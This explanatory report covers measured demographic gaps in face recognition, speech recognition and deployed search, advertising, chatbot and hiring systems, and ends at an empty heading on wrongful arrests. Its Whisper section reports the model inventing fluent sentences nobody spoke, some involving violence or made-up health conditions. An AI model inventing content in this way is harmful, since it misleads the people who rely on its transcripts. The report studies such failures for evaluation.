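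Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, reversing the gap seen in other algorithms. Grother later noted that some Chinese algorithms had higher false match rates for Europeans.

In database searches, false positives were more common for African American women, but some developers' software had no detectable gap. According to NIST, the most equitable search algorithms were also among the most accurate. Search software may avoid the gap because it can use the other faces in the database to check whether a match score is unusually high, which a one-to-one comparison cannot do.

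### The most accurate algorithms today

Algorithms have improved a lot since then. In one of NIST's tests, the best algorithm in January 2025 missed 0.13% of true matches at a false match rate of 0.003%, and misses at that setting had fallen to a third of their 2020 level. Harder photographs still cause many more errors. The Federation of American Scientists cites a leading algorithm that missed about one true match in 500 between police photographs, but one in 30 when matching self-service kiosk pictures with visa photographs.

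The gaps in false matches remain large even among the best algorithms. The Federation's analysis of NIST's figures from March 2025 gives the following ratios:

| Comparison | How many times as high the first group's false match rate was |
|---|---|
| West Africans and Eastern Europeans, average of the top ten algorithms | About 23 |
| Women and men, average of the top ten | About 4.6 |
| People over 65 and people aged 20–35, average of the top ten | About 2.9 |
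| West African women over 65 and Eastern European men aged 35–50, top algorithm | 358 |

For the top algorithm, the false match rate rose from about one in 15,000 for the Eastern European men to about one in 50 for the West African women. Both rates are higher than NIST's overall target of 3 in 100,000, presumably because NIST measures these rates only on pairs of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, who look more alike than two random people.

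The figure of 358 is the least reliable in the table because it compares the worst of 50 small groups with the best, which exaggerates the gap. The averages are a better guide, but they could still be distorted by cameras and lighting, which may differ between countries. Filing mistakes could also distort them. If an official files two photographs of one person under different names, the test counts a correct match as false, and such mistakes may be more common in some countries. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation that his firm usually finds a ratio of only about 1.5 between racial groups in practice. That is one company's private experience, so it carries much less weight than NIST's tests, but it is a reason not to assume that NIST's ratios apply to every product.

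NIST published new results in September 2026. The leading algorithms in one-to-one comparison had changed, but the disparities between groups persisted (Singal, 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*). The leaders in database search had also changed, and TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose to the top ranks (Singal, 2026, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*). A buyer therefore needs figures for the exact version on offer, because last year's figures may describe different products.

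A large gap in error rates matters more in a police search than at a passport gate. Few travellers at a gate carry someone else's passport, so false matches are mainly a security problem, and an honest traveller whom the software fails to match can try again. In a police search, the person in the photograph is often not in the database, and a false match can make an unrelated person a suspect.

### The software behind Britain's police database

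British police search the Police National Database with software from the German company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software with photographs of 401 volunteers, most of them from acting agencies and some from the police cadets. The laboratory added their photographs to a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose photograph it had left out.

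When the right person was in the database, the software put that person first in all but three searches, if the laboratory set no threshold. The differences between groups appeared mainly when the person was missing. The table shows the share of those searches that returned a false candidate at each threshold, and, in the last row, how often the software found people who were in the database:

| | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
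|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False candidate: white | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.04% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| False candidate: Asian | 43.7% | 18.6% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| False candidate: Black | 51.0% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| False candidate: Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| False candidate: Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Right person found, all groups | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |

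At 0.80, the differences between white subjects and the other two groups, and between Black women and Black men, were statistically significant. Asian men had a higher rate than Asian women, although the difference was not significant, and an overall comparison of women with men would therefore have been misleading. Rates also varied by age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

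The figures follow the pattern of the bell curves. As the threshold rose from 0.70 to 0.80, errors fell in every group, but the rate for Black subjects went from about 4 times the white rate to more than 100 times. The second ratio is very rough, because the white figure of 0.04% probably comes from a single search. The figure for Black women is also imprecise, because it comes from 60 women, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 5% and 15%. Neither problem casts doubt on there being a large gap.

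Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated the false candidates, but the software then missed 13.1% of Black subjects, 8.7% of white subjects and 2.1% of Asian subjects who were in the database. It missed 17% of the Black men. A threshold of 0.85 looks like a better compromise, because it left few false candidates and still found 97.4% of the people in the database.

However, the police database holds about 19 million photographs, roughly 100 times as many as the test database. If the software compares photographs one by one, a false positive identification rate of 0.2% in the test would rise to nearly 20% on the police database. This is only a rough estimate, because the mix of people and the quality of the photographs also differ from the test. But it shows that a threshold that works for 180,000 photographs may be too low for 19 million.

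The mix of people the police search for also affects who appears as a false candidate. The laboratory estimated the share of top false candidates from each group at a threshold of 0.70, assuming the people in the searches matched recent arrests in England and Wales. Black women were 1% of those arrested but would make up 9% of the top false candidates, while Asian men were 7% of those arrested and would make up 27%. White men were 69% of those arrested and would make up 29% of the top false candidates, still the largest group because police arrest so many of them. The laboratory therefore points out that the mix of people in the searches can matter more than bias in the software.

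These results are for software from 2020. Cognitec has since released several updates, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The government's *Summary* says that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches for people in its database. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces had lobbied against a more accurate setting because it produced fewer potential suspects.

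### The IDEMIA replacement

The government has chosen software from the French company IDEMIA for its new national service. The National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same photographs, which allows an unusually direct comparison. The software made no errors at thresholds from 3052 to 3981 because no wrong person scored above 3051 and the right person never scored below 3981.

Lower thresholds, which a sensible operator would have no reason to choose on these photographs, show how the software behaves when it does make errors. The table compares the two programs at settings where their overall false positive identification rates were similar:

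| Group | Cognitec, 2.7% overall | IDEMIA, 2.0% overall | Cognitec, 13.1% overall | IDEMIA, 10.0% overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% | 38.5% | 15.6% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 7.5% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 2.1% | 20.9% | 11.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 2.8% | 15.8% | 12.6% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 7.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 7.8% |

IDEMIA's errors were spread much more evenly across groups. Black women still had the highest error rate at both settings, but at 2.0% overall the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

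The system could still make errors in police work despite its perfect score on this test. Finding no false candidates in 3,914 searches is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.08%. If false candidates increased in proportion to the size of the database, the rate could reach 8% with 19 million photographs. The safe range of thresholds would probably also be narrower in police work. A larger database contains more people who resemble the person in the photograph, so the best false candidate tends to score higher, as NIST (2019) found. Blurred or badly lit pictures lower the score of the right person. The test photographs were mostly sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas police often search with pictures from security cameras.

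According to its second *Summary*, the government plans to use the laboratory's results and other evidence to choose the settings, and to monitor the service while it is in use. The most useful addition would be a test on a much larger database with real security-camera pictures.

### Training data, photographs and facial similarity

Poor photographs are a good explanation for many of the differences in miss rates. In NIST's 2019 study, African Americans had some of the lowest miss rates in police photographs, which were taken with equipment standardised to photograph all races well. In lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher miss rates. Causes of misses can include poor lighting of dark skin, too much light on fair skin, and awkward angles from cameras that aren't adjusted for very tall or very short people.

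False matches need a different explanation, because the gaps between groups persist in excellent photographs. NIST says they occur mainly because two faces are anatomically similar. Identical twins are the clearest case. The British test included one pair, and their photographs scored as high against each other as two photographs of the same person, so the laboratory excluded these comparisons. But similarity between individuals doesn't explain why the rate is higher in some groups than in others.

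A face recognition network may confuse people in some groups more often because they really do look more alike, or because its training data included too few of them for it to learn what distinguishes them. The Federation gives an extreme example, in which the training photographs include only one Black person. The network would probably learn to associate dark skin with that individual, and could then produce similar feature vectors for two dark-skinned people whom others easily tell apart.

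The Chinese algorithms are good evidence that training matters, because they should have had the same difficulty if East Asian faces were simply harder to tell apart. They were probably trained on more East Asian faces, although a developer's country is only a rough guide to its data. The British comparison also suggests that training matters. Cognitec's and IDEMIA's software received the same photographs, so the difference in their gaps must come from the software. It might come from the training data, the design of the network or the way the developer trained it.

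Scarcity in the data is unlikely to be the full explanation, because recognisers retrained on equal numbers of faces from each group were still not equally accurate. Groups with equal numbers of images can also differ in other ways. The training set BUPT-Balancedface has equal numbers of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, but researchers later found that the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger in the pictures. Hairstyles and beards also vary between groups and may make some people easier or harder to recognise. The higher error rate for women is especially hard to attribute to one cause. It appeared across algorithms and datasets in NIST's 2019 study, but in the British tests it did not appear at every setting among Asian or white subjects.

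NIST says only that gaps in false positives can result when a group is under-represented in the training images. It does not say how much of any particular gap this explains. NIST tests finished algorithms, and companies seldom disclose their training data, so its results show the size of a gap much better than its cause.

The Federation of American Scientists examined successive algorithms from leading companies and found that some had greatly reduced the ratio of error rates between groups within two or three years. Others had not, and in some cases the ratio grew even as total errors fell. The improvements suggest that developers can reduce at least part of the gap. To find out which change was responsible, a company would have to retrain its current algorithm on a different mix of faces, keep everything else the same, and publish each group's error rates at one fixed threshold.

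## Error rates on real speech

Researchers measure speech recognition errors by comparing the software's transcript with one that a person typed. The person's transcript is a less certain reference than the identity of a face in a passport photograph, because transcribers can mishear an unfamiliar dialect and have to decide whether to keep every "um" and false start.

### Sound and expectation

A recogniser looks for the words that best explain a recording. Teaching slides from the University of Washington outline the classic design. An *acoustic model* links the recording to speech sounds, a pronunciation model links those sounds to words, and a *language model* estimates how likely a sequence of words is. If *X* is the recording and *W* a possible sequence of words, the recogniser picks the *W* that maximises:

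*P(X | W) × P(W)*

The term *P(X | W)* measures how well the words fit the sound, and *P(W)* measures how plausible they are as a sentence. Many newer systems do both jobs in one neural network. One half of OpenAI's Whisper turns audio into numbers, and the other half is a language model that writes text from them, as Zolkepli explains in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026).

A speech recogniser will score the correct words as a poor match for the sound if few people in its training recordings shared the speaker's accent. It will also score them as unlikely if its training text contained little of the speaker's grammar or vocabulary. Both failures can occur without the prejudice that language models have shown towards written African American English.

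Many speakers drop the last consonant of a cluster, so that "test" becomes "tes". This is common in African American English, but *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) describes it as a feature of many English dialects. According to Mojarad and Tang (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, 21 words differ from "tes" by a single sound, including "guess" and "ten". Suppose someone reads out "write test today" without the final "t", and the recogniser has met few such pronunciations:

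| | "test" | "Tess" |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the sound, *P(X \| W)* | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Plausibility in the sentence, *P(W)* | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Product | 0.00005 | 0.0003 |

The recogniser writes "Tess". If training on more recordings of this pronunciation raised the sound's fit with "test" from 0.05 to 0.40, the product for "test" would be 0.0004 and the recogniser would get it right. A more helpful sentence would also correct the error. After "I passed my driving", "test" might be a thousand times as plausible as "Tess", which easily outweighs the sound fitting "test" 12 times worse.

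### Five companies' systems in 2020

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam et al., 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. It used 2,141 short clips from each group, matched by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, and it was highest for Black men, at 0.41. Microsoft's system did best (0.27 for Black speakers and 0.15 for white speakers) and Apple's did worst (0.45 and 0.23).

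Average error rates understate the practical difference. The systems got at least half the words wrong in 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers', and a transcript with that many errors may be useless. *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) found that such failures made African American users feel like outsiders.

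The team then looked for the cause. Missing vocabulary was not the problem, since Google's system, for example, knew at least 98.7% of the words the Black speakers used and 98.6% of those the white speakers used. To test the language models, the team used *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of words a model considers reasonable at each point:

*perplexity = exp( −average of log P(word | preceding words) )*

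The companies' language models were not public, so the team tested three that were. All three predicted the Black speakers' words better than the white speakers', partly because the Black speakers used fewer different words. GPT-2's perplexity, for instance, was 45 for Black speakers and 55 for white speakers (lower is better). The models did worse on some African American grammar. "He a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, against 67 for "He's a pastor". But such grammar was rare in the interviews. In a sample of clips averaging 47 words, a linguist counted 3.5 features of African American pronunciation per clip and 0.5 of grammar.

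The most informative test used 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age had said in identical words, such as "and my mother was a":

| System | Word error rate, Black speakers | Word error rate, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| IBM | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Amazon | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Google | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Microsoft | 0.13 | 0.07 |

Koenecke and colleagues traced this gap to the acoustic models, since word choice could not explain it. The gap probably arose because developers had trained those models on too few recordings of Black speakers.

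Differences in region or recording could still contribute to the gap, even when speakers said identical words. The white speakers all lived in California and the Black speakers in the eastern United States, and interviewers recorded one Black community on cassette tape in 2004. Results from Rochester, New York, suggest that dialect was the main cause. Black speakers there used few features of African American English, and their median error rate was 0.20, close to the 0.18 for white speakers in Sacramento. However, only 13 of the speakers came from Rochester.

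### Pronunciations behind the errors

Scott, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, avoided the regional problem by comparing four groups from Washington State, including Yakama people, who are Native American. Everyone read listed words in the same frame, "write ___ today", so neither grammar nor vocabulary could differ. The systems date from 2022:

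| Speakers | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| African American | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| Yakama | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% | 21% |
| Chicano | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

Each group had only four speakers, so one person who is hard to understand could shift a figure noticeably. Still, a gap among people from one state reading the same words is good evidence for the acoustic explanation.

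The evidence about particular sounds is weaker. The systems wrote "neck" for "next" and "tess" for "test", and they wrote "cot" for "caught" when the speaker pronounced the two differently. Scott and colleagues conclude that vowels cause much of the disparity, and suggest that the systems learned mostly from people who pronounce "cot" and "caught" alike. But the three features they report in detail, two involving vowels and one involving consonant clusters, coincided with only 13 of Apple's 1,854 errors for African American speakers. White speakers also simplified consonant clusters slightly more often than African American speakers did.

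Mojarad and Tang measured how dropped consonants affected wav2vec 2.0, an older open recogniser, in 34 hours of interviews with African Americans from Washington, DC. Dropping the final consonant raised the error rate on the affected words by about 2.6 percentage points, after allowing for differences between speakers and words. Errors like "Tess" for "test", where the system writes a word one sound away from the word spoken, made up only 7.9% of the errors on the words they studied, so the worked example shows a real kind of error but not the most common one.

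### Sixteen systems from 2021 to 2025

Many developers expect larger models and more data to close such gaps. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested this in *Connecting the Dots* by running 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. For each set, they took the accent with the highest average error rate and subtracted the rate for mainstream American English, or for standard southern British English in a set from Britain and Ireland. Most of the other accents were those of people who speak English as a second language.

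The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of these, the British and Irish set, it grew again in the latest releases. With 16 systems, a correlation must exceed about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so this test could miss a moderate improvement. The study is therefore better evidence of unreliable progress than of no progress.

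Some newer systems were much less accurate than older ones. The error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 percentage points higher with Meta's MMS than with an earlier version of OpenAI's Whisper. These are separate products, and Meta built MMS to cover more than 1,000 languages, so the gap does not show that an update made an existing product worse. But a customer who switched to MMS because it was newer would have got many more errors when transcribing Nkore.

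Metzger and colleagues calculated the average setback by taking every pair of systems in which the later one was worse and averaging the increase in errors. In the set with the 65-point jump, the average setback was 14.4 points for Nkore speakers and 2.6 for mainstream American speakers. The average setback was significantly larger for the minority accent in six of the eight sets. Part of this difference may reflect how high the error rates already were, since a 20% rise in errors adds more points to a rate of 30% than to one of 3%. The comparison for unscripted speech is also weak because its American baseline is a single recording of one of the researchers.

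### How a standard test hides the gap

A developer could make a speech recogniser worse for some speakers without noticing. Suppose 95% of a test set is mainstream American speech and 5% is speech in another accent. An update cuts the error rate on the mainstream speech from 5% to 3% but raises it on the accented speech from 25% to 45%. The overall rate falls from 6.0% to 5.1%, so the update looks like an improvement.

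Real test sets can be even more lopsided. Of the 1,800 transcribed hours in VoxPopuli, a collection of parliamentary speech, 29 are English in 15 European accents. The "clean" half of LibriSpeech favours speakers whom an older American system already transcribed well. FLEURS covers many languages, but it uses native speakers for each one, and its English is mainstream American.

Metzger and colleagues also checked which test sets developers had used for the 16 systems in the study. Only 12 of 61 evaluations used a set designed to cover a range of accents, whereas mainstream American English was always included. Developers were therefore much more likely to notice a system getting worse on mainstream American English than on other accents. This uneven testing is a plausible cause of the pattern, but the study did not test whether developers who check more accents end up with smaller gaps.

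### Trials with added dialect data

There is little evidence from retraining recognisers on added dialect speech. Scott and colleagues cite Olatunji and colleagues (2023) as showing that better data can improve recognition of African-accented English. That work is on AfriSpeech-200, which contains 200 hours of English in 120 African accents.

Mojarad and Tang supplemented wav2vec 2.0 with text rather than audio, adding a separate language model trained on transcripts of African American interviews. Errors on the words they studied fell by 35%, from 12,734 to 8,283. This figure exaggerates the benefit, because the transcripts included the interviews used for testing. The study also had no white speakers, so it doesn't show whether the gap between African American and white speakers narrowed. Dropping a final consonant raised the error rate by 3.1 points with the language model and 2.6 without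 it, which suggests that better word prediction does not make up for a weak acoustic model.

### Languages with few recordings

The same problem is worse for speakers of little-recorded languages, and English dominates the web text from which a system might learn which words to expect. In November 2025 Meta released a system for more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no recogniser had covered before. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) groups the languages by how much transcribed speech was available for training. There were more than 50 hours for 249 languages, 10 to 50 hours for 881, and less than 10 hours for 549.

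For the 549 languages with the least data, the larger model's average *character error rate* was 18.0%. This is the word error rate computed on characters, which suits languages that do not put spaces between words. Only 36% of the 549 languages had a rate below 10%, the paper's standard for good quality. That standard is modest, because if one character in ten were wrong at random, 41% of five-letter words would contain an error, although real errors tend to cluster and so affect fewer words.

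Whisper covers 99 languages and remains far more widely used. Zolkepli, who works for a Malaysian company, counted about 4.6 million downloads a month of its large-v3 version, against 55,000 for NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2. Canary's average word error rate is lower (8.1% against 9.9%), but only on the 25 European languages it supports. Zolkepli tested three versions of Whisper, and two adaptations that another group had made for Malay, on 20 clips in each of 58 languages:

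| Model | English audiobooks, word error rate | Typical language, character error rate | Silent clips that produced words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 4.5% | 9.7% | 85.7% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 61.9% |
| Whisper turbo | 3.5% | 7.8% | 59.5% |
| Malay version of large-v2 | 3.5% | 105.1% | 35.7% |
| Malay version of turbo | 10.6% | 125.9% | 16.7% |

Whisper large-v3 had a character error rate below 15% in 35 of the 58 languages. Its average across all 58 was 30.5%, four times the typical figure, because its error rates were very high in some of them.

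The Malay version of large-v2 matched large-v3 on English audiobooks but was useless in most other languages, which a test in English alone would have missed. On recordings of real Malaysian speech, it got 42.3% of words wrong, compared with 35.4% for the original large-v2. Adapting a model to a community's language can therefore make it less accurate for that community. This result doesn't show that the local data caused the extra errors, because the developers changed more than the amount of Malay in the training data.

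### Invented sentences

The last column of the table covers text that nobody spoke. When the audio contains little information, Whisper's language model may still write a fluent sentence. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) studied this in recordings of people with *aphasia*, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and of a comparison group without it. One speaker described someone calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller".

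In April and May 2023, Whisper invented text when transcribing 1.4% of the 13,140 clips. The rate was 1.7% for people with aphasia and 1.2% for the comparison group. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something potentially harmful, such as violence, a made-up health condition or a false link to a website. The team found possible inventions by running each clip through Whisper twice and looking for differences, so it would have missed any sentence invented identically both times.

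Long pauses are a likely cause. Speech was absent for 41% of the time in the aphasia recordings and 15% in the others. By the team's regression, that difference alone would raise the odds of invented text by about 28%, which would explain a good part of the observed gap. Other people who pause often, including some second-language speakers, may also be at risk.

By December 2023, only 12 of the 187 clips that had reliably produced inventions in Whisper still did so. None of the clips produced inventions in systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI or Rev AI, but the comparison was unfair to Whisper because the team had chosen clips on which Whisper failed. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, ran the same six services on a broader set of clips and again found inventions only in Whisper. Of the 56 inventions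 they confirmed, 53 were in transcripts of people with aphasia. Their transcripts date from October 2023, so they don't show how the rival services' current versions perform.

Ordinary errors were also more common for people with aphasia, by 6 to 10 percentage points in all six services. The average word error rate was 7% for the comparison group, 13% for people with fluent aphasia and 21% for those with non-fluent aphasia, who struggle to produce words. The ranking of services changed when Mei and colleagues removed fillers and repetitions from the transcripts, with Amazon overtaking Whisper. All six people with aphasia whom they asked preferred the cleaned-up transcripts because they were closer to what they had meant to say.

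Versions of Whisper that people still use continue to invent text. In Zolkepli's test, large-v3 wrote words for 26 of 42 clips of room noise and for 97% of 600 clips of music. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40.3% from another test without speech. These rates are far above 1.4% because the clips contained no speech. Zolkepli also ran the model without a separate program to detect speech, which is a common safeguard.

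Some remedies reduce invented text but introduce other errors. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a retrained version of Whisper, produced no harmful inventions on the aphasia recordings that had triggered them, but got stuck repeating text on ten. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) found that signals inside Whisper can help flag invented text without a correct transcript for comparison. The Malay version of turbo, whose developers had added recordings without speech to its training data, produced the least text on silence of the models in Zolkepli's table. But it recovered only 41.1% of phrases that were actually spoken, against 69.8% for large-v3, and left out 58% of clips of repeated speech. That could be a serious fault for people who repeat words because of a speech disorder.

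Zolkepli got better results by also training on synthetic speech containing the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, so that the model learned when to write them and when not to. The best model wrote words for only one of the 42 silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. On real recordings without speech, chosen because a recogniser had failed on them, it still invented words 47.8% of the time.

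## Observation of search, advertising, hiring and policing systems in use

Observing systems in use lets researchers study factors that are missing from laboratory tests. Users' clicks can change what a system shows, companies have commercial incentives, and errors can lead to someone losing a job or going to prison. But researchers seldom have access to the model or its data, and they can't change one factor while holding everything else fixed. Some regain part of that control by running searches or buying advertisements themselves.

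### Arrest adverts beside Black names

Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, described an early case in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013). She searched Google and the Reuters news site, which carried Google's adverts, for the names of more than 2,000 real people whose first names were given mostly to Black or mostly to white babies. Some adverts from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records, asked whether the person had been arrested, while others only offered information.

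On the Reuters site, 60% of the company's adverts beside Black-associated names contained the word "arrest", compared with 48% beside white-associated names. On Google, the figures were 92% and 80%. The adverts appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for anyone with the searched name.

The cause is uncertain. An advertiser could give Google several texts for one search, and Google's software gradually showed the most-clicked text more often. Instant Checkmate told Sweeney that it supplied the same texts for groups of surnames, regardless of first name. If so, the skew probably came from users' clicks. Suppose 1.1% of users clicked the "arrest" text beside Black names and 1.0% clicked the neutral one, with the rates reversed for white names. Software that always chose the more-clicked text would eventually show "arrest" almost only beside Black names, although users' behaviour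 barely differed. Sweeney could not check either company's records, so the advertiser's choice of texts remains a possible cause. Her searches date from 2012 and are weak evidence about adverts today.

### Women in image search

Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, counted the women and men in the top Google Images results for 45 occupations and compared them with US employment statistics. Women were 11% of the people shown for "CEO" but 27% of actual chief executives, and 25% of the people shown for "author" but 56% of actual authors. Women were over-represented in some other occupations, such as telemarketing, where they were 64% of the people shown but half of actual telemarketers. For nearly half of the occupations, the two shares were within five percentage points. Overall, the results slightly exaggerated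 stereotypes and slightly under-represented women.

This design can't separate the effect of which pictures were available on the web from the effect of how Google ranked them. Users' clicks may also have contributed, since participants in the same study preferred results that fitted the stereotype of an occupation.

Metaxa, Gan and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison in *An Image of Society* with data from 2020 and found little improvement since 2015. They estimated that women would make up 42% of the people in the search results for an occupation with equal numbers of women and men. Google had changed its results for "CEO", but Feng and Shah (2022), in *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, found that adding "United States" to the search returned mostly pictures of men. This suggests that Google had corrected particular searches rather than the ranking as a whole.

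### Identical adverts, different audiences

In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought adverts on Facebook and targeted them all at the same audience. Facebook reported the gender of the people reached but not their race, so the team used public voter records from North Carolina to build audiences in which Black and white people lived in different areas, and inferred race from where Facebook had delivered each advert.

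Adverts for jobs in the lumber industry reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, and the audience for jobs with taxi companies was 75% Black. These are the most extreme cases, and the figures for race are less exact than those for gender.

Facebook chooses which advert to show by auction. In simplified form, each advert competes on:

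*value = bid × estimated chance that the user will respond + quality of the advert*

Suppose a lumber company bids $1 per click on a job advert, and the software estimates that 2% of men and 1% of women would click. Leaving quality aside, showing the advert to a man is worth 2 cents and showing it to a woman is worth 1 cent. If a rival advert is worth 1.5 cents for everyone, all the men see the lumber job and none of the women do. The auction turns a difference in the likelihood of clicking into a yes or no decision about who sees the advert, as a hard threshold does with scores in a classifier.

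To find out where the estimates came from, the team made stereotypically male and female pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank picture but software could still read it. Delivery was skewed almost as much as with the visible versions, so users' reactions to the pictures could not explain the skew. This is strong evidence that Facebook's software classified the pictures and predicted who would be interested. It presumably learned to predict this from earlier behaviour, but the team could not examine the training data.

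Bidding by other advertisers can skew who sees an advert, even if the software predicts that women and men will respond equally. For *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Lambrecht and Tucker ran an advert in 191 countries for careers in science and technology. Over 20% more men than women saw it, although women who saw it were at least as likely as men to click. Other advertisers were willing to pay more to reach women, so a campaign set to get the most views for its money reached more men.

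Differences in qualifications could also explain why job adverts reach men and women unevenly. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested this explanation in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*. They bought pairs of adverts for jobs with similar requirements but different proportions of men and women in the workforce, such as delivery drivers for Domino's and for Instacart. Facebook showed the Domino's advert to a larger share of men than the Instacart advert, matching the difference between the companies' workforces. LinkedIn did not do this, which suggests that the skew is avoidable.

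After a settlement with the US Department of Justice in 2022, Facebook's parent company Meta began adjusting the delivery of housing adverts so that the people who saw them better resembled the audience the advertiser had chosen. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, found that this reduced the disparities but raised the cost of reaching each person. They tested another method that avoided this increase.

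### How ChatGPT ranks places

In *The Silicon Gaze* (2026), Kerche, Zook and Graham studied cultural dominance in ChatGPT by using 20.3 million queries to compare countries, cities and neighbourhoods on questions such as where people are smarter or more beautiful. Richer places, especially in North America and Western Europe, generally ranked higher, and many African countries ranked near the bottom for intelligence.

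Some of the questions have no defensible answer. Others, such as which place is safer, can be checked against statistics, so an answer that favours one place is not necessarily biased. The researchers also wrote the questions themselves, and someone planning a holiday seldom asks which of two countries has smarter people. The audit therefore maps the model's associations in far more detail than real conversations would, but it doesn't show how often users encounter them.

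Kerche and colleagues attribute the pattern to uneven data and design choices, and argue that such bias is intrinsic to generative AI and that developers cannot correct it. Uneven data is a likely cause, given how much training text is in English. However, an audit of one finished product cannot show that a bias is impossible to correct. In hiring experiments, newer models have lost or reversed the preference for white names found in one older model. Nobody has shown whether a similar change is possible for bias about places, or whether trying to make it would only teach the model to decline the question.

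### Amazon's abandoned hiring tool

Much of what outsiders know about Amazon's hiring tool comes from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a Reuters report by Jeffrey Dastin. His sources were five unnamed people familiar with the project. They said that a team in Edinburgh began work in 2014 on software that gave applicants one to five stars. The team built 500 models and trained them on ten years of résumés, most of them from men.

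By 2015 Amazon had noticed that its hiring tool did not rate applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs more common on men's résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Engineers made the models neutral towards some of these terms, but could not guarantee that the models would not use other proxies for gender. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

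Dastin's account is consistent with historical bias in the data, with gender entering through proxies. But Dastin does not explain what outcome the models learned to predict, so label bias may also have contributed. The effect on applicants is disputed. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied solely on them, while Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. There is no public evidence that the tool kept any particular woman from being hired.

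### The case against Workday

In 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to process job applications. He alleged that the software had screened him out of more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. Workday denies discriminating and says that its customers control their own hiring decisions.

The judge ruled in July 2024 that the case could proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge ruled in June 2026 that Workday must face class-action claims of algorithmic discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. They describe the case as the first to target algorithmic hiring decisions so broadly.

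The rulings so far allow the claims to go forward but do not decide whether they are true. A hundred rejections are also weak evidence by themselves. If the decisions were independent, someone with a 5% chance at each job would be turned down by all 100 employers 0.6% of the time. With a 2% chance, as is the case for many popular jobs, that rises to 13%.

Selection rates for each group would be much better evidence. US regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a group's rate deserves scrutiny if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. A tool that advanced 30% of men and 20% of women would fall below this threshold, because 20/30 is about 0.67. A low ratio would not establish the cause. A lawsuit can force companies to disclose records that researchers could not obtain.

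### Wrongful arrests in the United States

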